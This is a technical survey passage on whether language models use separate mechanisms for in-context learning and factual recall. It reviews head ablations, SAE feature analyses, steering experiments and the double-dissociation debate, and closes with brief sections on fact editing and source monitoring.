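Their method, LOCOS, scores a head by what it adds to the right answer. The contribution from position $j$ in the prompt is

$$\phi_j = u^\top(\alpha_j W_O v_j)$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight, $W_O v_j$ is what the head would write from that position, and $u$ is the direction that raises the right answer's logit. LOCOS adds up the contributions from the passage that contains the answer and subtracts the contribution from an average stretch of the same length elsewhere in the prompt. In their worked example, a 12-token passage contributes 4.7 and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3. An average 12-token stretch of the rest contributes 58.3 × 12 / 2,988 = 0.23, so the difference is 4.47. A head that promotes "Yuki" equally from every position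 would score zero.

Gema and colleagues tested six models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families. They disabled a head by replacing its query, the vector that determines where it attends, with an average query. They measured the effect on NoLiMa, a benchmark that has prompts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and questions that can't be answered by matching words. They scored each output from 0 to 1 with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely it matches the right answer.

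In Qwen3-8B, disabling the top five LOCOS heads lowered the score from 0.401 to 0.321, and disabling the top 50 lowered it to 0.000. Disabling the top 50 heads from the older word-matching method lowered it to 0.292, and disabling random heads never lowered it below 0.358. Disabling the top 50 LOCOS heads lowered the score to nearly zero in five of the six models and to 0.077 in the sixth, Qwen3-32B.

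They then asked closed-book questions about which country a city is in, 100 popular general-knowledge questions, and simple sums. Accuracy stayed near its original level. To combine the two results, they define a *dissociation score* for removing $k$ heads:

$$\mathrm{DS}(k) = \frac{R_0 - R(k)}{R_0} - \frac{P_0 - P(k)}{P_0}$$

Here $R$ is the retrieval score, $P$ is the average accuracy on the three closed-book tasks, and the subscript 0 marks the value before any heads are removed. A dissociation score of 1 means the model has lost all of its retrieval and none of its closed-book accuracy. With 50 heads removed from Qwen3-8B, the first term is (0.401 − 0.000)/0.401 = 1. If closed-book accuracy fell from 90% to 88% (invented figures), the second term would be 0.02 and the dissociation score would be 0.98. In every model, LOCOS reached a higher peak score than the other three methods of choosing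 heads.

The score could hide a loss of recall because $P$ averages three tasks. If city–country accuracy fell from 90% to 60% while the other two stayed at 90%, the average would fall only to 80%, and the dissociation score would still be 0.89. Gema and colleagues state that recall stayed near its original level, so this example doesn't cast doubt on their result, but the tasks should be reported separately so that a loss on one of them is visible.

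This is some of the best evidence for separation, and it covers the same kind of fact as the RAVEL set. In Geva and colleagues' account of recall, attention heads extract "France" from the enriched vector at "Paris". If recall still works without the 50 retrieval heads, other heads either normally do this extraction or can take it over.

The experiment covers only half of the crossed design, because Gema and colleagues did not remove a set of heads that recall depends on. They removed the 50 heads with the lowest LOCOS scores, but this harmed neither retrieval nor closed-book accuracy. Recall could therefore simply be more robust to losing heads than retrieval is. The closed-book questions are also much shorter than the NoLiMa prompts, so some of the LOCOS heads may matter for handling long texts in general. None of the tasks requires learning a rule from examples. Researchers could test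 whether the same heads matter for rule learning by disabling them on Word Content prompts.

The list of heads also depends on the method used to rank them. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by activation patching instead, only two of the top ten matched the LOCOS list in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B. They therefore treat the top heads as important as a group, not as individually essential.

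### In-context heads and parametric heads

Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, selected one set of heads for copying and one for recall, then tested each set on both tasks. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Their open-book questions came with passages in which a false answer replaced the true one. For example, a passage about Versailles names Carrie Underwood as the successor of Louis XIII, so the model can answer "Carrie Underwood" from the passage or "Louis XIV" from memory.

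They measured each head's *relevance* by tracing the answer's logit backward through the model and dividing the credit among the heads. They then calculated, for each head $h$,

$$D_h = \text{relevance to the false answer, open-book} - \text{relevance to the true answer, closed-book}$$

with both terms averaged over many questions. The 100 heads with the highest scores are *in-context heads*, and the 100 with the lowest are *parametric heads*.

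The two groups can't overlap because they come from opposite ends of one ranking. A head with a relevance of 0.9 in both settings scores 0 and enters neither group, while a head with 0.3 open-book and 0 closed-book scores 0.3. The method therefore leaves out heads that contribute about equally to copying and recall. Since the method guarantees that the groups are separate, the evidence has to come from the ablations.

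In Llama, removing 20 heads from either group lowered performance in that group's own setting by 14% to 64%, depending on the dataset and type of passage. Removing all 100 lowered it by 44% to 69%. The model did about as well on open-book questions without the parametric heads, and slightly better when the passage was false. But removing the in-context heads made it noticeably worse on closed-book questions, even though these have no passage.

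In a crossed ablation, this pattern means that recall also depends on the in-context heads or is easier to disrupt. Kahardipraja and colleagues favour the first explanation, because a closed-book prompt still contains a question. They divided the heads that process the prompt into *task heads*, which read the question, and *retrieval heads*, which copy the answer from the passage. They tested these and the parametric heads in three ways:

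- **Task heads.** They recorded the outputs of 40 task heads on a biography followed by a question such as "What was his profession?", then inserted them into a different biography with no question. The model usually answered the missing question about the new person.
- **Parametric heads.** They recorded the outputs of 50 parametric heads on "John Backus was born in", then inserted them into a question about Helena Bonham Carter's occupation. Llama answered "computer scientist".
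- **Retrieval heads.** They put the title of a poem in the middle of a biography and forced the heads' attention onto it. The model usually repeated the title.

For each intervention, the table gives the share of the intended answer's words that appeared in the output, followed by the result with random heads.

| Model | Task heads | Parametric heads | Retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 94.8%; 18.0% | 38.8%; 6.7% | 93.5%; 15.9% |
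| Mistral | 88.5%; 9.5% | 44.0%; 13.0% | 97.0%; 8.6% |
| Gemma 2 | 88.0%; 7.5% | 34.8%; 6.8% | 87.4%; 3.9% |

The Backus example shows that recall can combine a person supplied by the parametric heads with an attribute specified in the question. The parametric heads' outputs came from a prompt about where Backus was born, but the model gave his occupation because the question was about Bonham Carter's occupation. Recalling a country from "The city of Paris is located in the country of" also requires the model to identify from the prompt which attribute to give. Task heads are therefore good candidates for components that in-context learning and recall share, much like the task-execution features described earlier.

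The groups are also less distinct in Gemma 2, where some task heads are parametric. When Kahardipraja and colleagues used only the task heads that were also strong in-context heads, the success rate for triggering the question about birth dates fell from 99% to 22%. Using fewer heads may explain part of that drop.

Their results also suggest that there is no single set of heads for following instructions. The task heads for answering questions didn't make the models translate, but a different set of 15 heads did. With those 15 heads, Llama's Spanish–French translations scored 31.5 on BLEU, a measure of similarity to a reference translation, compared with 33.2 when the prompt asked for a translation and 1.0 with random heads. The 15 heads respond to a stated instruction, so the test doesn't show whether the model would use them to learn a task from examples.

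### Heads that serve both sources

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) had earlier identified two similar groups, memory heads and context heads, in the later layers of language models. Pruning one group or the other increased the models' use of internal memory by 44.0% and of the prompt by 38.5%.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the same component can carry both information from the prompt and stored knowledge. According to a summary by Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, a slight change in the degree of conflict can turn a context head into a memory head, or the reverse. The effect of changing several heads together also isn't the sum of their separate effects.

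Suppose a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London, and a head adds 2.0 to the logit of "London" and 1.8 to the logit of "Warsaw". A classification based on the difference between these figures would make it a context head. If a slightly different prompt changes the figures to 1.8 and 2.0, the head would be classified as a memory head, although its effect has hardly changed. Removing the head would weaken both answers in either case.

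The ablations by Kahardipraja and colleagues show a similar problem. The researchers removed increasing numbers of in-context heads from a model given false passages, then measured how often it gave the original, true answer.

| In-context heads removed | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 12.0% | 13.3% |
| 20 | 24.1% | 35.6% | 27.7% |
| 60 | 35.1% | 37.6% | 20.3% |
| 100 | 16.9% | 45.9% | 9.2% |

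If these heads only helped the model answer from the passage, removing more of them should not make the true answer less common. That holds for Mistral. In Llama and Gemma 2, the true answer became more common at first, then less common as more heads were removed. This fits the finding that recall needs some of the in-context heads. In Gemma 2, the true answer was less common with 100 heads removed than with none removed.

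If an attention head serves both in-context learning and factual recall, engineers who remove it to suppress one risk damaging the other. Such a head does not prove that the two share a sparse feature.

### Evidence from weights and training

Besides heads and features, this comparison can use directions in the space of a model's weights. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) looks for memorization in these directions. A direction's curvature measures how sharply the model's loss bends as the weights move along it. The method approximates this curvature with K-FAC and averages it over many texts, so it emphasises directions that consistently affect the loss across texts.

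Suppose a model uses a direction in its weights only to reproduce one memorized text out of 1,000. If the curvature along that direction is 50 for that text and zero for the rest, the average is 0.05. A direction with a curvature of 1 on every text has an average of 1. A direction that is sharp for one memorized text can therefore look flat on average, and researchers can use this difference in average curvature to decide which parts of the weights to edit.

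In one of the paper's examples, an edit of this kind improved a model's answer to the Boolean expression "False or not (True) and False". That suggests an edit can preserve or even improve some reasoning, but evaluating the expression involves neither recalling a fact nor reading one from a passage. To test whether recall and copying are separate, researchers would need to ask the same factual questions open-book and closed-book after the edit. If only closed-book accuracy collapsed, recall would depend on weights that copying doesn't need. Testing the edited model on Word Content prompts would show whether learning a rule needs those weights.

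*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that in-context learning emerges earlier in a transformer's training than a rival strategy called CIWL, which draws more on the weights. Training can eventually favour CIWL, so in-context learning fades. When the examples in the prompt matched the query, CIWL lost this long-run advantage and in-context learning persisted. The training data can therefore help determine which strategy a model ends up with.

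"Coopetition" combines cooperation and competition. Two strategies can compete because they need the same parts, or because each has its own parts and only one can determine the answer. A decline in one as the other grows is compatible with either explanation, so it doesn't show whether the strategies use separate parts. CIWL also differs from recalling a stored fact, such as which country Paris is in, so the result is only indirect evidence about factual recall.

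### Steering a model between memory and the prompt

Other studies try to control whether a model uses its prompt or its memory. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) describes two of them. SpARE (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the study closest to the question of sparse features, uses an SAE to find features that correlate with the model's choice of source. Changing those features can push the model toward either source. Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to choose between the two sources and found that a single direction in one layer worked as a continuous control.

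Farahani and colleagues steered models without fine-tuning them. They wrote pairs of contexts that both contained the same false answer. For Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, one context said that the ridge was in the Americas, and the other mentioned the Americas in a sentence about garden seeds. They averaged the model's activations over 7,642 examples covering 27 kinds of fact, and took the difference:

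$$v = \mu_{\text{irrelevant}} - \mu_{\text{relevant}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

Adding $v$ with a positive $\alpha$ makes a relevant passage look more like an irrelevant one, so the model should ignore it and recall the true answer. A negative $\alpha$ should make the model copy from a passage it would otherwise ignore.

Steering worked in both directions, but the researchers conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall. In Gemma2-2B, a strength of −3 was enough to induce copying, with little effect on fluency, whether they applied it at the false answer in the passage, at the subject or at the last token. Restoring recall required a strength of +30, applied at the false answer, and made the output less fluent.

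"Easier" here refers to the strength, the choice of position and the loss of fluency, not to the success rate. On PopQA, one of the two sets of questions, steering Gemma2-2B at the best layer produced the true answer 66% of the time when the target was recall and the copied answer 34% of the time when it was copying. The tenfold difference in strength is also hard to interpret, because recall worked best at layer 6 and copying at layer 12. If $v$ had a length of 1 at layer 6 and 5 at layer 12, a strength of 30 would move the activation by 30 and a strength of −3 would move it by 15, so the first would move it only twice as far.

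The instructions may also favour copying, since the model was to copy the shortest exact answer from the context if there was one and use its own knowledge otherwise. Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that this may affect the result. In the smallest model they tested, OLMo-2 1B, both kinds of steering were much weaker.

They also traced how steering restored recall. Attention to the false answer changed immediately at the layer where they added $v$. In later layers, it fell while attention to the subject rose, and the true answer then became more probable than the copied one. They call this "jamming" because it keeps the model from using the false answer in the passage.

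### Why a switch does not show separation

Switching a model from copying to recall shows only that the model can produce two answers and that something determines which one it gives. It does not show that copying and recall have separate mechanisms. Deleting a false passage from the prompt would also make the model recall the true answer, and jamming the copying has much the same effect inside the model.

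A small example shows how a switch can work even when both answers depend on the same feature. Let $s$ be the strength of a shared feature and $g$ a gate between 0 and 1, and suppose

$$\text{logit of copied answer} = 6\,s\,g, \qquad \text{logit of recalled answer} = 6\,s\,(1-g)$$

With $s = 1$ and $g = 0.8$, the logits for copying and recall are 4.8 and 1.2, so the model copies. Lowering $g$ to 0.2 reverses the logits, and the model recalls. Although changing $g$ switches perfectly between the two answers, setting $s$ to zero eliminates both. Steering changes $g$, so it can't show whether $s$ exists. A feature that acts like $g$, as the SpARE features might, selects between the two capabilities rather than belonging to either.

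Knowledge conflicts create another problem, because the copied and recalled answers compete for probability. Suppose the copied answer has a logit of 4, the recalled answer has a logit of 3, and these are the only possible answers. Their probabilities are 73% and 27%. If an ablation lowers the copied answer's logit to 0, the recalled answer's probability rises to 95%. Its logit is still 3, so the increase doesn't reflect better recall.

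Researchers can avoid this confusion by reporting the logits for both answers and by testing each source without a conflict. They can measure recall with closed-book questions and copying with questions about made-up entities, then check whether the features that control the choice also affect these tasks. If ablating such a feature changes the answer in a conflict but doesn't change performance on either simpler task, the feature probably only helps select the source.

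### How the model and the wording shift the balance

Whether a model answers from memory or from the prompt also varies more than it would if a simple switch controlled the choice. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller tested 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. Their main test used 47,299 prompts that each state a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then ask for that country's capital.

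Larger models tended to give the memorized answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between model size and use of memory across six kinds of fact. But some small models copied the answer from the prompt because they hadn't memorized the fact. Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and all the GPT-2 models named none of the book authors correctly, even when the prompt didn't contradict the correct answer, so their copying isn't evidence that they favor the prompt over memory.

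Post-training had no consistent effect on the models' use of memory. Average use fell by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and by 5.0 points in the Reasoning version of Ministral-3, but rose by 20.9 points in the Instruct version.

The wording of the question often mattered more than any of this. Qwen3-14B gave the memorized capital 0% of the time when the prompt used a question-and-answer format, but 95% of the time when the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name. Both prompts contained the same false statement, and the model's weights were unchanged.

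Irrelevant text could also greatly change how often a model answered from the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens about plant-cell biology between the false statement and the question. The share of answers taken from the prompt rose from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B but fell by 38.8 percentage points in the 3-billion-parameter base version of Ministral-3. A passage of similar length that elaborated on the false claim increased this share in all 31 models.

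If the phrase "Of course" can switch a model from copying the passage to recalling a fact, a head that seems to promote recall with one prompt wording may not do so with another. Researchers should therefore use several wordings when they select heads or features, and include only facts that the model can recall without a passage.

The layer may also matter. Fouilhé and colleagues read the vector at the last position after each layer as if it were the model's final output. In all four model families, the preference for one answer became clear only in the second half of the network. Hoang and colleagues studied layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, just before the midpoint of its 26 layers. If Gemma follows the same pattern, their dictionaries describe the model before its choice between copying and recall is easy to read.

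## What separate feature sets would and would not imply

Hoang and colleagues found no features in common between the sets they selected for in-context tasks and the set they selected for city–country facts. It is tempting to conclude that a language model follows its prompt and recalls facts by separate mechanisms. That conclusion depends on four claims, and each needs evidence that the one before it doesn't supply:

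1. The selected sets have no features in common.
2. The two capabilities have no features in common, including features that nobody selected.
3. Each capability survives the removal of the other's features.
4. The two capabilities run on separate mechanisms.

### From separate sets to separate mechanisms

The first claim holds for the three dictionaries that Hoang and colleagues tested. Feature splitting could produce the same zero result, so researchers still need to check the claim with newly trained dictionaries and compare the features' directions.

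The second claim also requires the sets to be complete. The RAVEL mask can't select a feature that is equally strong at every city's name, so such a feature could appear only in the in-context set even if both capabilities need it.

Removing a set of features tests whether a task needs it. To test whether the set is sufficient, researchers would keep those features, replace everything else, and check whether the model can still do the task. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, favour comparing circuits because a circuit is meant to be both necessary and sufficient for a task. The nine TopK features for Word Content would pass such a test if the model still chose the right label when every other layer-12 feature was set to the strength it has on a prompt with the labels swapped.

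Even if in-context learning and factual recall used entirely different features, removing the features for one might disrupt the other. The model rescales the residual stream vector according to its overall size before a later component reads it. Suppose a recall feature has strength 3, a copying feature has strength 4, and their directions are at right angles. The vector has length 5, so dividing by the length gives 0.6 and 0.8. Without the copying feature, the length is 3 and the recall feature's value rises to 1. The ablation changes the recall value that later layers receive, even though recall never used the copying feature. Testing the third claim therefore requires a crossed ablation with matched controls.

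A successful crossed ablation at layer 12 would still leave the other layers untested. Two separate features at that layer may both depend on one earlier head. The two tasks could also share a component after layer 12, such as a head at layer 20 that reads both features and turns each into an answer. To rule out this kind of sharing, researchers would have to repeat the crossed ablation at other layers, and on heads and MLPs as well as features.

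Researchers also need to decide what makes two mechanisms separate. In an idealised example from Beckmann, a single MLP both combines the features "Michael" and "Jordan" into "Michael Jordan" and retrieves "plays basketball" from its weights. Combining inputs and recalling stored information seem like different operations, but any matrix multiplication fits either description. Each output is a combination of all the inputs, and each input also triggers a stored row of weights. The mathematics alone can't decide between the two, so Beckmann suggests a measurable criterion, the *connectivity ratio*. For output feature $k$,

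$$\mathrm{CR}_k = \frac{\max_i |w_{ik}|}{\sum_i |w_{ik}|}$$

where $w_{ik}$ is the weight from input feature $i$. Weights of 9, 0.5 and 0.5 give a ratio of 0.9, which suggests that one input triggers a stored association. Weights of 4, 3 and 3 give 0.4, which suggests combination. The ratio is still only a proposal. If it proved useful, it could show whether two capabilities use the same weights in different ways, which a list of shared heads and MLPs can't.

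### What a double dissociation can establish

A crossed ablation shows a *double dissociation* if removing each feature set damages only that set's own capability. The term comes from neuropsychology, where it means that one patient can do task 1 but not task 2, and the reverse is true of another patient. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes a well-known pair. After surgery on both temporal lobes, the patient HM could still repeat six digits but couldn't commit new events to long-term memory. The patient KF had normal long-term memory after a head injury, but when he heard two digits he could repeat only the first. The leading theory at the time was that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory, and KF's case was strong evidence against it.

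Many psychologists took such pairs as evidence of separate modules in the mind. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, challenged this with a small neural network that turned letters into meanings and meanings into sounds, with no separate components for concrete and abstract words. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that, for concrete words, the network therefore relied more on its recurrent connections, which feed activity back into the network, and less on its feed-forward ones. As a result, cutting feed-forward connections impaired abstract words more than concrete ones, while cutting recurrent connections had the opposite effect.

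Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, replied that this is mainly a dispute about the word "module". Two parts of the network contribute to the two kinds of word to different degrees, so damage to them has opposite effects. People can disagree about whether to call those parts modules. On this view, Plaut's result shows that a double dissociation is evidence that two parts differ in what they do, but not that each part belongs to one task.

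Bullinaria was more concerned about accidental results. In a small network, single connections can matter so much that random damage produces convincing double dissociations. These disappeared in larger networks, though sometimes only with tens or hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units needed for the task. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett attribute the apparent dissociations in their single-mechanism network to the two tails of a bell curve. Researchers who damage a network in many ways and report only the most extreme cases will find some in each direction.

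Davies defends double dissociation as ordinary scientific evidence. It can make one theory more likely than another, but it doesn't prove that modules are separate. Two tasks might use overlapping systems, for example, or use all the same parts to different degrees. A small invented example shows how the second case could arise with features. Let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths of two features, and suppose the right answer leads its closest rival by

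$$\text{in-context lead} = 3a + b - 2, \qquad \text{recall lead} = a + 3b - 2$$

With $a = b = 1$, both leads are 2 and both answers are right. Setting $a$ to zero changes the in-context lead to −1 and the factual recall lead to 1, so only the in-context answer becomes wrong. Setting $b$ to zero swaps these results, so only the factual recall answer becomes wrong. Measured by accuracy, this is a perfect double dissociation, even though both capabilities use both features. The sharing is visible only in the leads, where the answer that stays right loses half its lead each time.

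A single shared system can also produce something that looks like a double dissociation if the two ablations differ in severity. Suppose the model scores as follows, with invented figures:

| Features removed | In-context accuracy | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Set X | 90% | 60% |
| Set Y | 20% | 40% |

X seems to matter more for recall and Y more for in-context learning. But both scores are lower without Y, so removing X might do mild damage and removing Y severe damage to the same system. This table would result if in-context learning withstood mild damage but failed under severe damage, while recall declined steadily. To address this problem, Davies uses the psychologist Tim Shallice's method of comparing the two ablations on each task. In-context accuracy should be higher without X than without Y, and recall accuracy should be higher without Y than without X. The second condition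 fails here, since recall is 60% without X and 40% without Y.

Even a result that passes this test may not show separate mechanisms. In another example from Shallice, two patients have blind spots in different parts of the visual field, so each sees where the other can't, but this doesn't imply that vision has a separate module for each spot. Similarly, removing a France feature might harm recall only for French cities, and removing a Japan feature only for Japanese ones, yet the model could still use the same mechanism to recall both sets of facts. A double dissociation between in-context learning and recall would therefore be stronger evidence of separate mechanisms if it were much clearer than those between different facts.

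*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) notes earlier evidence that graded damage can produce crossed deficits even in a system without separate modules. It treats a lesion as a stress test of the model's behaviour, which may not reveal what the damaged part normally does.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) shows that removing overlapping sets of attention heads can have very different effects on a model's answers. It looks for sets whose removal makes the answers resemble those of people with Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting and ungrammatical, or Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but often makes little sense. Across 13 pairs of these sets, excluding heads with tied rankings, the two types shared 383 heads, compared with 156 expected by chance. The overlap was significant in nine of the pairs.

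The unit of analysis may also affect the result. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) tests for double dissociation by removing whole subspaces, or groups of directions, from recurrent networks that judge either motion or colour. Researchers could do the same with the subspace that each candidate feature set spans, if the sets are too small to span the entire residual stream.

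Chater, who worked with Bullinaria on damaged networks, concludes that double dissociation isn't a reliable general principle for discovering structure and that researchers should judge each case on its merits. Davies's position is similar but differs in emphasis. For in-context learning and recall, a double dissociation that passed Shallice's test would be good evidence against a single shared resource at the layer tested, but it wouldn't show whether the same heads write or read both sets of features.

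### How removing a feature changes the output

Hoang and colleagues also compared what the two groups of features do to the model's output. Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA), removes the same feature in many contexts and checks whether the logits change in a consistent way. For feature $j$ in context $c$, the effect of removal is

$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \text{logits}\bigl(\hat{x}^{(c)} - z_j^{(c)} v_j\bigr) - \text{logits}\bigl(\hat{x}^{(c)}\bigr)$$

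where $\hat{x}^{(c)}$ is the SAE's copy of the activation and $z_j^{(c)} v_j$ is the feature's contribution to it. The result is a vector with one number for every token in the vocabulary. If the number for "France" is −2, removing the feature lowered the logit of "France" by 2, so the feature had been supporting that answer.

At layer 12, removing a feature always moves the activation along the same line, since $v_j$ is fixed. Any variation in the direction of $\Delta_j^{(c)}$ therefore comes from how the later layers respond in each context. To measure this variation, Hoang and colleagues scale each effect to length 1, written $u_j^{(c)}$, and take the average cosine similarity over all pairs of the $n$ contexts:

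$$C_{\mathrm{ray}}(j) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{c \neq c'} u_j^{(c)} \cdot u_j^{(c')}$$

The *directed-ray score* is the average cosine between a feature's effects on the output, taken over all pairs of contexts. Suppose that, in a vocabulary of two tokens, the effects in three contexts are (−2, 0), (−5, 0) and (0, −1). The first two point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1. The third is at right angles to both, so its cosine with each is 0. The score is (1 + 0 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.33. A feature counts as a *directed ray*, meaning it has one consistent effect on the output, if its score is at least 0.80.

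A low score can occur when the effects point in opposite directions along one line, form a few clusters, or stay within a space of a few dimensions. FEGA tests for each of these patterns and labels the effects *diffuse* if they spread over many dimensions. It labels a feature's geometry *undefined* if the feature fits none of its descriptions. FEGA needs at least eight contexts with a measurable effect and uses at most 64.

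The four in-context tasks gave 239 feature selections across the three dictionaries, with each feature counted once for each task that selected it. Of these, 159 had undefined geometry. Of the other 80, 74 were diffuse, three were directed rays, and three had effects within a low-dimensional space.

The RAVEL features more often had some structure. Of those with enough measurable effects, 14.0% in the ReLU dictionary, 36.3% in the TopK dictionary and 30.3% in the Matryoshka dictionary had low-dimensional effects. The totals include features with undefined geometry, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with the figure of 74 out of 80. The table uses the same totals for both groups, calculated from the published counts, and gives the share of features with low-dimensional effects, excluding directed rays.

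| Dictionary | In-context, all eligible | RAVEL, all eligible | In-context, excluding undefined | RAVEL, excluding undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.7% | 14.0% | 3.3% | 36.5% |
| TopK | 2.0% | 36.3% | 4.8% | 58.4% |
| Matryoshka | 1.9% | 30.3% | 3.4% | 53.5% |

The difference is large either way, although each in-context percentage represents a single feature. It doesn't extend to directed rays, which made up 3 of the 239 in-context selections (1.3%) and 25 of the 10,632 eligible RAVEL features (0.2%). The higher in-context rate means little with so few cases, and two of the three in-context rays may be the same Matryoshka feature, selected for both Word Content and PrOntoQA. But the counts are no reason to expect factual features to have a single consistent effect on the output more often than in-context features do.

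### Whether the answers explain the difference

The tasks may cause part of this difference. RAVEL answers are all countries, whereas the answers in Literal Sequence Copying can be almost any word. Hoang and colleagues recognise that copying "apple" and copying "car" must affect different logits, and they attribute this to the feature's role. But this also means that the FEGA label depends on how many different answers the prompts have.

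FEGA's results for a feature can depend on how many different answers the contexts have, even when the feature does the same thing in each one. Suppose a copying feature always supports the right answer, and removing it lowers that answer's logit by 1 and changes nothing else. If 64 contexts have 64 different answers, the effects are all at right angles to each other, so the directed-ray score is 0. Eight dimensions, the most that FEGA allows for a low-dimensional label, capture only 8/64 = 12.5% of the variation, below the required 90%. If the same 64 contexts had only eight possible answers, eight dimensions would capture all of it. If they all had the same answer, the score would be 1 and the feature would count as a directed ray.

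Real ablations change many logits at once, so the effect of the answers is probably less extreme. But this effect could also make factual features look more structured than they are. A feature for France is active mainly on prompts about French cities, where the right answer is always "France", so its contexts vary less than those of a copying feature active on every prompt.

Token Translation partly tests whether varied answers cause diffuse effects wherever the answers come from, because its answers vary widely but come from stored German words. All 25 translation selections with a defined geometry were diffuse, which fits that idea. But the 90% rule probably left out features for particular German words, so the translation features may mainly represent the instruction to translate.

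The prompts about made-up cities suggested earlier would allow a better comparison, because the answers for both capabilities would be countries. If the in-context effects became low-dimensional, the original difference came largely from the answers. Researchers could also measure only the change in the right answer's logit, which would show whether a copying feature consistently supports the right answer across prompts with different answers.

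### Editing facts without harming use of the prompt

If the two capabilities had separate mechanisms, a developer could correct or delete a stored fact without making the model worse at using its prompt. For example, deleting a person's home address from the model should not stop it from reading the address in a letter the user provides.

In the closest published test, Kahardipraja and colleagues removed 100 parametric heads from Llama 3.1 8B. Closed-book performance fell by at least 44%, while open-book performance stayed about the same. This suggests developers can greatly weaken recall with little harm to copying from a passage.

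Deleting one fact is a much narrower change than weakening recall in general, and the experiment didn't test whether the model could still learn a rule from examples. To test an edit directly, researchers could swap the RAVEL features so that the model places Paris in Japan, then check that it still answers "Brazil" when a passage says Paris is in Brazil, copies "Paris" from a random string, and follows a code in which "Paris" is a trigger word. They should also run the same checks after swapping random features that are equally active.

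Even if in-context learning and factual recall use separate mechanisms, an edit to one could still harm tasks that need both. A model that had lost its stored German words would fail at Token Translation, however well it followed the examples. An edit can also be safe when the two capabilities share a feature. If both used a general feature for countries, a developer might still be able to change the association between Paris and France without altering that feature.

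### Steering one capability alone

Separation would also let a developer strengthen or weaken one capability without affecting the other. However, Hoang and colleagues conclude that a fixed steering direction may be unsuitable for copying and similar operations, because the required change depends on the word in the prompt. Changing a direction for a factual feature may also alter related outputs, such as a city's language along with its country.

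This limits what a developer can make the model say, but the developer can still weaken an operation. Removing the nine TopK features for Word Content severely hurt performance on that task, even though none of the nine was a directed ray. The intervention was the same on every prompt, but the later layers changed the logits differently each time. A feature can therefore be useful for suppressing a capability even if it isn't useful for promoting a particular answer. It is still unknown whether such suppression would leave recall intact.

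### Monitoring where an answer came from

A monitor could use separate features to show a user whether an answer came from the prompt or from the model's memory. Hoang and colleagues cite a distinction between *input features*, which mainly respond to patterns in the text, and *output features*, which have an understandable effect on what the model produces. An input feature might be enough for a monitor, because the feature would have to respond reliably to the source but wouldn't need a consistent effect on the output.

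The existing feature sets don't yet support such a monitor. The in-context features are active on at least 90% of the in-context prompts for their task, but Hoang and colleagues don't report how often they are active when the model recalls a fact. Suppose a feature is active for 95% of answers taken from the prompt and 20% of recalled answers. If 100 of 1,000 answers come from the prompt, the feature will be active for 95 of those and for 180 of the 900 recalled answers. Only about 35% of the answers the monitor flags would have come from the prompt.

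Features for both sources may also be active at once. If a passage places Paris in Japan, the model might represent both "Japan" and "France" before it produces an answer. A monitor that detects both would show that the sources disagree, but not which one the answer came from. If the passage correctly places Paris in France, either source would be enough to produce the answer, so the answer may not have a single source.

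Researchers could check a monitor by changing the passage and running the model again. If the answer changes to match the new passage, it depended on the prompt, but if it stays the same, the model probably recalled it. Researchers could then measure how well the features predict these results on new facts, new wordings and passages that agree with the model's memory.
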